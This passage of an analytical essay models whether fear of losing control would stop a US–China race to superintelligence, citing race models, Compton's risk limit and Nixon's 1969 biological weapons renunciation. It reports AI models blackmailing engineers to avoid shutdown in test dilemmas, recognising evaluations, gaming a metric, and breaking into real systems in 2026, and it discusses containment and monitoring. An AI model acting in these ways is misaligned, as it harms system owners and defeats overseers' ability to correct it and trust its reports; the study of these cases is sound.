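Suppose again that only Washington has the method, so its s is 0.99 and Beijing's is 0.85, with C at 5. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing also races, Washington's expected payoff from keeping the method to itself is about 0.1, because half the time the first superintelligence will be Chinese, with a 15 per cent chance of escaping. Sharing the method raises Washington's expected payoff to 0.45 and cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 8 per cent to 1 per cent.

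If Beijing is frightened enough to pause, however, Washington's expected payoff is 0.77 from keeping the method and 0.45 from sharing it. Sharing makes Beijing's machine safer, which removes the fear that made Beijing pause. It also raises the total risk slightly, from 0.8 to 1 per cent.

Whether Beijing would have paused depends on how much it fears American dominance. If losing safely would only mean missing the gains from winning, it pauses. If it expects dominance to do it harm greater than about 0.37 times the gain from winning, it races despite the 15 per cent risk. A government that expected dominance to threaten its survival would put that harm far higher. So the case in which sharing helps Washington is the more likely one, provided Washington recognises it.

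The United States has helped a rival with safety before, as when it advised Moscow on permissive action links. Hendrycks and colleagues mention another precedent, the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. In both cases the help made weapons or materials harder to misuse but did not make them more useful in a war. An alignment method would do both, since an army can do much more with a superintelligence that obeys it than with one that might not. Russia was also in no position to compete for dominance when Nunn–Lugar began.

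The receiving government might not trust the gift, either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could deter thieves by announcing, truthfully or not, that they had hidden backdoors in their model weights. A Chinese engineer who received an American alignment method would have to consider whether it contained something similar. Publishing the method for researchers everywhere to examine would reduce this worry, but would also make the method available to everyone else.

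Once both states have a working method, something other than fear of an accident has to restrain them. Sabotage could still do so, and so could a much smaller prize. With C at 5 and s at 0.99, a joint pause is stable only if W is below about 0.15, so the loser must get at least about 85 per cent of what the winner gets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for something in this direction, with many countries supervising a slow intelligence recursion, tolerating little risk and agreeing to share the benefits. That agreement is again a promise that somebody has to keep after becoming very powerful. Joint supervision may help more, because if several countries run the project together, no single country gets the power to break its word.

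### What could justify the belief

A 1 per cent risk is more than 3,000 times what the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test, when scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His limit was a chance of three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such risks with that standard.

It is also very hard to show that a risk is as low as 1 per cent. For an ordinary product, an engineer could show this with 95 per cent confidence by running about 300 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can test superintelligence this way, because humanity might not recover from a single failure. The evidence has to come from weaker systems, and it is unclear how far it applies to stronger ones.

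Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones. Good behaviour in tests can also mislead. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be 0 per cent misaligned when Anthropic tested it, but the model had recognised the tests.

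Experiments at Anthropic show how training can produce a similar illusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 per cent. But training directly on such similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on separate audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

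The researchers got better results by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, a situation quite unlike the test. This training did as well as the largest set of imitation dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. It also helped to train the model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. This benefit lasted through later training.

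So some alignment training does carry over to very different situations. This is real progress, and a government could reasonably raise its s a little in response. But in December 2026, seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because researchers have found methods that generalize well in particular experiments but cannot yet count on a new method to do so. Neither finding shows how a system far more capable than its makers would behave.

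Alignment is also not getting easier to check. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Researchers can look at a model's internal activity instead, but they are still developing the techniques. Knowing about a flaw is also not enough to remove it. After Claude models broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.

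If a breakthrough comes suddenly, it may well come from AI systems doing alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that found ways to reduce all ten failures they worked on in small models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after about six hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

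Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks already existed for them. No benchmark exists for whether a superintelligence is hiding a goal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the same study, calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, as opposed to counting known failures. The study does not support the conclusion that AI systems could fix the remaining problems as fast as these, but a government might draw that conclusion after seeing them fix ten in a few weeks.

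Automated research could also produce a false breakthrough without any AI system trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could lead to catastrophically misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), causing researchers to trust a badly misaligned AI. People who know the subject already miss small errors of this sort. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team analysed the logs of one reasonably successful run and found that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric, which the researcher in charge had missed despite knowing the task well.

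Hendrycks and colleagues have a deeper objection to the idea that one side could solve alignment, which is that control has to be a continual process. They accept that developers can control individual AI systems reasonably well today. But in an intelligence recursion, developers would have to steer a whole population of AI researchers that keeps redesigning itself, and each new generation might defeat the safeguards that worked on the last. They compare this to running a large institution that can drift from its mission. They would limit the systems' capabilities and goals, cut them off from the internet, monitor them constantly, have people review their work, and keep upgrading all of these measures.

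If they are right, no method could justify permanently raising s to 0.99. A state's chance of keeping control would depend on how well it continued this work at each stage, and much of the work is slow. Thorough human review, for example, limits machines to human speed. B and s would then be linked in the model, as Roussel and colleagues assumed, and a state that used its breakthrough to race ahead would lose much of the safety that had persuaded it to start.

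## Whether fear stops the race or moves it to a perceived limit

If control needs fresh work at every stage, a government also has to decide at every stage whether to go on. A government that fears losing control could choose a middle course between racing and stopping, and keep building up to the most capable system it thinks it can still control. If two rivals both did this, they would be competing close to the point where they could lose control, and either could misjudge where that point was.

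### A limit that nobody can see

Engineers can test the system they have, but the decision is whether to build the next one. They could only be certain where they would lose control by passing that point. Until then, two people can look at the same record of safe systems and disagree about whether the next one will be safe.

Suppose a laboratory has built ten generations of AI without losing control. One engineer assumes that every generation carries the same unknown risk. If she began with no idea what that risk was, a standard rule of probability puts the chance of disaster in the next generation at one in 12, down from one in two at the start. Her colleague thinks that control will fail at one of the first 20 generations, and that each was equally likely to be the one. For him, the risk in the next generation has risen from one in 20 to one in ten, because the ten safe generations have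 ruled out half the possibilities. Each success should therefore make her less worried and him more worried. A government that wants to continue will prefer her advice, but the record can't show which of them is right.

Small risks also add up. A government that would refuse a step with a 10 per cent risk might accept one with a 2 per cent risk, but 20 of those smaller steps carry a total risk of 33 per cent.

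Rivals will put the limit in different places, partly because each sees only its own tests. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that scientists, intelligence analysts and political leaders think about uncertainty differently even within one government, and that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Suppose each government's estimate of the limit is as likely to be too high as too low. A single government that builds up to its estimate has a 50% chance of going too far. If two governments do this and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes too far is 75%. A wide safety margin would prevent this but is hard to keep in a race.

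### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much care rivals would take. Jeffrey Ding cites this model when he doubts that a long American lead would make the race safer.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Going from full safety to none therefore adds one point, which matters less relative to differences in capability when μ is large. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

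A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the second team can barely overtake it by choosing 0.3, and winning that way would be worth 0.3 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

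These are the risks of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take large risks in such a race, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With the importance of capability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

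Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead gains less from cutting corners. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own often increases the risk further, since two teams that discover they are level will both drop their precautions. But it can reduce the risk when μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) and e (the enmity between teams) are both low. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent if they know each other's capability and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

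The risks in the table are so high partly because a disaster in this model is never worse than total defeat, which means C is 0 in the terms used for the other models. If fear is added to the payoffs as a positive C, the leader's safety becomes (1 + C) times its lead, divided by e. For two hostile teams that know each other's capability (e = 1, μ = 2), the risk falls from 42 per cent to 8 per cent when C is 5, and to 0.5 per cent when C is 100. Fear therefore makes this race much safer but never stops it, because when the two teams are close, the leader still takes as much risk as it must to stay ahead.

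Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims. They also suggest secrecy in some situations, but admit it would hinder trust.

### Luck, and knowing where a rival stands

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up for two states but adds luck. A higher score improves a state's chance of winning but no longer guarantees it, and that chance follows the same S-shaped curve that Roussel and colleagues use. How much a higher score helps depends on m, the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and 73 per cent when m is 10.

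More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Decisiveness also determines whether states should know about each other's progress. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drop precautions when they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The σ of 0.1 in the earlier worked examples corresponds to an m of 10, so with those numbers two frightened governments would be safer not knowing how close they were.

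Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take, and it then spent heavily to build one in secret. If AI follows this pattern, states will be most tempted to drop precautions near the end of the race, when their systems are most capable.

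Two further results apply to AI. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care, because each benefits less from its own caution. And if one state minds disasters less than the other, the more careful state also cuts back on safety to keep up.

Overestimating a rival can be as dangerous as knowing that it is close. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case and others to illustrate their model, which provides weaker evidence than a test would. The missile race also carried a greater danger of war than of an accident during development.

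In both models, somebody always builds the technology, and each competitor knows exactly how much risk it is taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states wait, and finds that a laggard may wait to use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Letting states wait does not solve the harder problem, which is that a real government could choose what it thought was a safety of 0.99 and get 0.85.

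### Approaching the edge on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling studied states that deliberately move towards a shared danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described the brink of war as a curved slope where people can stand but are more likely to slip the further down they go. If two climbers are roped together, one can frighten the other by stepping down the slope, without threatening to jump, because they would both fall if he slipped. Brinkmanship means raising a risk, which neither side fully controls, until one side gives way.

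The break-even formula from the case for accepting risk shows which state gives way first. If the alternative is subordination, a state holds out until the risk of catastrophe exceeds (1 + L)/(1 + C). Suppose two states both put the loss from subordination, L, at 2, but one puts the loss from catastrophe, C, at 10 and the other at 100. The first holds out up to a risk of 27 per cent and the second only up to 3 per cent. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore weakens a state's bargaining position and gives it a reason to hide that fear.

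A race to superintelligence resembles brinkmanship, but giving way does less to end the danger. In the Cuban missile crisis, both sides could back away from war once Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. A state whose AI project has frightened its rival into stopping is closer to superintelligence than before and may well carry on, so the rival is still in danger after conceding.

### Three in a million

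Any government that builds up to a limit has to decide how much risk is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues take their standard from the first atomic test. In their account, Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control, and they compare several powers doing so to Russian roulette. If five powers each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 per cent.

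The story about Compton is less well supported than this suggests. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the number to a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a threshold and said that ignition was "simply impossible". Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives a different number, one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

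The date is also wrong. Bethe told Horgan that the worry arose in 1942, and Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's visit to Compton to July 1943. Germany did not surrender until May 1945, so when the two men talked, they thought Hitler might get the bomb first. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is the reverse of "better dead than Red". Yet the two men, who feared both the enemy and the bomb, decided to press on and work out the danger along the way, so their fear moved the race to a perceived limit instead of stopping it.

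The Manhattan Project's scientists had a much better way of finding the limit than AI developers have, because they could calculate it. A 1946 report by three of them, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published with his article, adds that Edward Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that it reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein also suspects that Bethe later played down how much the question had worried people. Bethe's statements did grow firmer over time. Time reported that he had earlier told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Compton, by Bethe's account, never saw the calculations.

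No equation gives the chance that a superintelligence will escape control, and any argument that seemed to establish that chance would have to be very reliable. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a mistake, and a 1 per cent risk of disaster if it does, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit of three in a million. Testing would not help much either, because it would take about a million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below that limit.

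Compton's limit of three in a million may still be a reasonable standard, whoever first proposed it. With about eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 24,000 deaths on average, and a 10 per cent chance to 800 million. If the alternative is joint restraint, a state that accepts a 10 per cent risk treats extinction as only nine times as bad as winning is good, while one that follows Compton's limit treats it as about 333,000 times as bad. Nobody could now show that an intelligence recursion met that limit, so a government that adopted it would have to stop.

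### Would a warning shot stop the race?

Tan doubts that a limited disaster would show governments where the danger begins and frighten them into cooperating, as many people expect. He calls such a disaster a warning shot, and his examples include a trading agent that crashes the markets and an AI that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid. His reason is that a higher C does not slow anyone down in his model and can even speed up a state that thinks it is the safer one. He makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to get governments to impose liability on developers or share the prize.

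But a warning shot would probably also lower s, the chance of keeping control. In his example, with V at 100, C at 1,000 and a deployment cost of 5, an accident that halves both sides' chance of control from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the preemption threshold only from 10 to 20, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy still deploys. A state with some doubt should wait before the accident if it sees more than a 9 per cent chance that its rival will wait too, and the accident lowers the required chance to 2.7 per cent. An accident that both governments watched together could easily create that much doubt.

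The effect of an accident also depends on which country has it. Suppose an American failure convinces everybody that the American chance of control is 0.45 and China's is still 0.5. If each expects the other to deploy, the American threshold rises to 122 and China's falls to −90, so the accident makes Washington more cautious but gives Beijing a reason to deploy first. Some Chinese reactions to the American incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Zhong Yan blamed American carelessness, and Huawei's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese developers should speed up.

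### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

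The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article, recalls that news of an OpenAI model hacking into Australian government servers broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The article describes the hack as the first sign that AI could cause hostile acts with no political decision behind them. In Schelling's terms, a climber could slide further down the slope without taking a step. The news came when it might have had the greatest effect, yet the understanding that Trump and Xi reached two months later covered only military uses of AI.

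OpenAI twice paused part of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes changes made before and after work resumed: frontier training now has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. By mid-November OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

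This counts against the strongest version of Tan's view, since a company in a close commercial race halted its most important work. But the pauses were short enough that OpenAI lost little of its position, and it resumed building more capable systems once it had improved its controls. A developer racing to a perceived limit would do the same after raising that limit.

Moving it may have been justified. A model without internet access has fewer ways to reach outside systems, so the new controls probably made the same work safer. They do less about the recklessness Anthropic found in its own models, because better containment hides it without removing it. A halt order also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the models that test the containment could share the flaws of the models inside it.

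The incidents may still change the payoffs, as Tan says a warning shot would have to. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the developer would pay such a fine, so it would not cancel out as the shared catastrophe does. However, some lawyers argue that the law exempts testing done for research. A fine on a company would also do little to restrain a government that had decided to build superintelligence itself.

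## Uncontrollability and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons because their effects might be impossible to control. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he warned that these weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and may cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He had "therefore decided" to renounce every method of biological warfare and limit research to defence. He also asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks.

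If Nixon meant what he said, the renunciation was self-restraint, since no rival had threatened him and Moscow had not promised to do the same. That would make it a strong precedent for the hope that fear of losing control could stop a race to superintelligence. But his secret order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), lists the decisions without giving reasons. It keeps chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and allows research into offensive uses of germs where defence requires it.

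Evidence of the reasons for the renunciation has to come from the six-month review that preceded the order. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, reconstructed the review in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), and again with Erin Mahan in a 2009 study for the National Defense University. Both accounts and the declassified papers show several motives.

### Who wanted what

The review began on 30 April 1969, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, sent a memo asking Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for a study of chemical and biological weapons. Laird wanted the study because he expected criticism of the government's policy to grow. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, reproduces the memo. Critics could already point to American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and to a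 1968 nerve gas test in Utah that had gone wrong and killed thousands of sheep.

Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office worked on the study. Their options for biological weapons ranged from keeping a full arsenal to doing only defensive research. By November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted only defensive research, according to a memo from Kissinger to Nixon reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014).

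The Joint Chiefs argued that the weapons were a cheap insurance policy. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told the National Security Council (NSC) on 18 November that the programme cost $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would take two to three years to reopen if it closed. The Chiefs also saw a use for germs that make people ill without killing most of them. At the *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) in October, Admiral Frank Vannoy described attacking an island with an agent that would cause a high fever for a week or ten days. He admitted that some children and elderly people would probably die.

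Laird wanted to renounce biological weapons partly to save chemical weapons, which he thought the United States needed for deterrence and was close to losing. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare because the government always discussed the two together. State Department officials advised their secretary to support him.

The President's Science Advisory Committee had already recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged the same advice on Kissinger in October and asked him to publicize the decision widely, because past inconsistency had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

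Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, was briefing members of Congress in closed session on the day Laird wrote his memo, according to the introduction to Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He also sent Kissinger papers arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and were of little use to the United States. He thought the weapons would work, and a memo he wrote that September described how a single aircraft could spread germs over a large area.

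The Joint Chiefs offered little resistance. Wheeler began the November meeting by asking to keep the stockpile, but later said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme. The meeting, which also covered nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides, took less than two hours.

### What officials meant by "uncontrollable"

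Uncontrollability appears in the secret papers, so Nixon's speechwriters did not invent it for the public. In an October summary, the National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" because nobody could be confident of confining their effects, even within a large target area. Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, published by the State Department as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, call the weapons' effectiveness and controllability "admittedly questionable".

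These passages mostly concern a military defect, though. A general who cannot predict where a weapon will take effect, or how many people it will disable, cannot plan its use. The staff summary gives uncontrollability as one of several reasons why lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They were also unreliable, probably redundant in a nuclear war, and slow. DuBridge estimated that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and the reply another two weeks to work.

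The larger fear, an unstoppable epidemic, came up only briefly. In October Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. In November DuBridge told Nixon that scientists did not know how the agents spread and were unsure about possible epidemics. Nobody in the minutes of either meeting argued that the weapons might come back and kill Americans, the fear that matters for self-restraint.

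The interagency paper of 10 November listed uncertain control first among its three objections to keeping lethal biological agents, but qualified this objection in a footnote. According to the footnote, tests to date indicated that users could control the agents in anything short of a strategic attack, provided they allowed large safety zones.

### What the field trials had shown

The American military had tested its biological weapons on a huge scale. Tucker's *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes trials in the Pacific in the 1960s in which jets sprayed infectious bacteria at night upwind of caged monkeys on a line of tugboats. One cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons for renouncing the weapons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the agents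 behaved fairly predictably, and none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global plague.

Other evidence makes the trials look less conclusive. The journalist David Hoffman read several thousand pages of reports on them in 2010 and discussed them with Meselson by email. He wrote in *nixon decision of 1969* (Hoffman, 2010) that the reports describe infectious doses spread over as much as 7,000 square kilometres. But their author had worked on the programme and had an interest in its success. Meselson had heard second-hand that an army general, Peter Olenchuk, considered the reports inaccurate and the tests unsatisfactory. Hoffman also found a memo showing that 12 of the programme's 30 tables for estimating casualties contained errors, some by a factor of ten. The military had used these figures since 1957.

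Even if engineers can predict how far a cloud of bacteria will drift, they may not know how many people will fall ill or whether the disease will become established in local animals. Science advisers under President Kennedy had opposed the Pacific trials for that last reason, Meselson told Hoffman, because wind or birds might carry the germs to South America. The army responded by spraying seabirds to show that the germs would lose their virulence during the flight, and the Smithsonian Institution ran a project to find the season when the fewest birds crossed the test area. The White House then let the trials go ahead. Fear of an escape changed the timing of the trials but did not stop them, much as Oppenheimer and Compton had continued their work while calculating whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

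Tucker is right that Nixon's warning of global epidemics did not fit the arsenal he was giving up. It makes more sense as a warning about where the technology could lead, since other laboratories might choose contagious diseases. Nixon probably was not thinking that far ahead. The physicist Richard Garwin told Hoffman that the science advisory committee had seen all the test results. Michael Guhin, who assembled the decision papers for Kissinger, thought Nixon might have received a summary but had decided for broader reasons. Meselson agreed that Nixon would have paid the tests little attention.

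### The reasons that counted for more

The nuclear arsenal was the main reason the decision was easy. In October, Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones, and the only answer he got was that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted. Nuclear weapons also deterred a biological attack. Wheeler himself said that the response to such an attack would have to be massive, whether conventional or nuclear.

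Uncontrollability alone cannot explain the change of policy, because germs were just as hard to control when the policy was much more permissive. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, the government had been prepared since 1956 to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective.

Tucker gives more weight to the fear of spreading a cheap means of mass killing. A country too poor to build nuclear weapons could grow bacteria, so a superpower had little to gain by showing others how. He thinks Nixon may have wanted other governments to believe that germs were useless, even though the secret trials suggested otherwise. The officials at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, but the November paper does not list this among its objections to a lethal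 arsenal. Meselson similarly guessed that Nixon believed biological weapons would make the world less manageable and American security less predictable. This is also a fear of losing control, but over a world with many armed states, and a government can have it even if it trusts its own laboratories completely.

Public protest explains the timing of Nixon's decision better than the decision itself. Wampler writes that the administration felt an urgent need to answer criticism made worse by the Vietnam War. Tucker adds that renouncing biological weapons may have helped Nixon deflect criticism over tear gas and herbicides while he kept the option of modernising chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more. Mauroni reads the minutes of the November meeting the same way. Nixon asked at that meeting for a "positive public statement", and the day after announcing the renunciation he had Kissinger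 tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

Diplomatic gain was probably a smaller reason for the renunciation. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the United States could support only if it limited itself to defensive research. But a State Department official called the British draft a low priority.

Historians have not agreed on exactly how much each reason for the renunciation mattered. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, Wampler notes, which suggests that neither thought he had given up much. The most reasonable reading is that the weapons' low value made renunciation possible and politics explains its timing. Uncontrollability contributed to the low value and also gave Nixon a reason that sounded good in public.

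### Toxins as a test

The decision did not cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Toxins are not alive, so they cannot multiply in a victim or spread from one person to another. If uncontrollability had been the main reason for giving up germs, Nixon could have kept toxins without contradicting himself.

The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum, one of the deadliest poisons known, and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that makes people sick. Laird advised keeping toxins if chemists could make them without bacteria, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made. Meselson (1970) recommended treating toxins as biological weapons in *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper he sent to Kissinger in January. He wrote that the United States would lose nothing important by doing so and would help rule out disease as a weapon.

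Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970, however they were produced. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the decision to Meselson alone. That may overstate his role, but his argument explains the decision far better than fear of an epidemic does. The United States gave up toxins because they were of little value to it and because a simple rule was easier to defend than one with an exception for bacterial poisons.

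### A treaty without inspectors

The renunciation quickly led to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It had no inspection system, even though American officials usually refused arms agreements they could not verify. The October minutes show why this one troubled them less. Richard Pedersen of the State Department pointed out that if the United States was going to limit itself anyway, it could judge the treaty by what it would gain. Another official thought that verification mattered less once the American programme was confined to research.

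That reasoning was sound as long as a Soviet violation would not change the balance of power. The director of central intelligence, Richard Helms, had planned to tell the November meeting that American knowledge of Soviet biological and chemical programmes was "very limited". Nixon went ahead without knowing whether the Soviet Union feared biological weapons or was producing them in large quantities. He did not need to know, because the American nuclear arsenal would still deter an attack.

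The Soviet Union signed the Convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had worked on such weapons since 1928, and in the early 1970s it added Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the Convention.

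Ed Regis, whose book Tucker was reviewing, calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker thinks this is too harsh, because many more countries would probably have developed biological weapons if the United States had continued its programme, though there is no way to count them. Even if Regis is right about Moscow, the United States lost little by going first, since keeping a few hundred pounds of anthrax would hardly have discouraged the Soviet effort.

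### Did Moscow believe it?

Many people in the Soviet programme apparently did not believe that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed there was a secret American programme. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He wrote that officials in Moscow still wanted a report that it existed, which suggests that the belief had become useful to them whether or not it was true.

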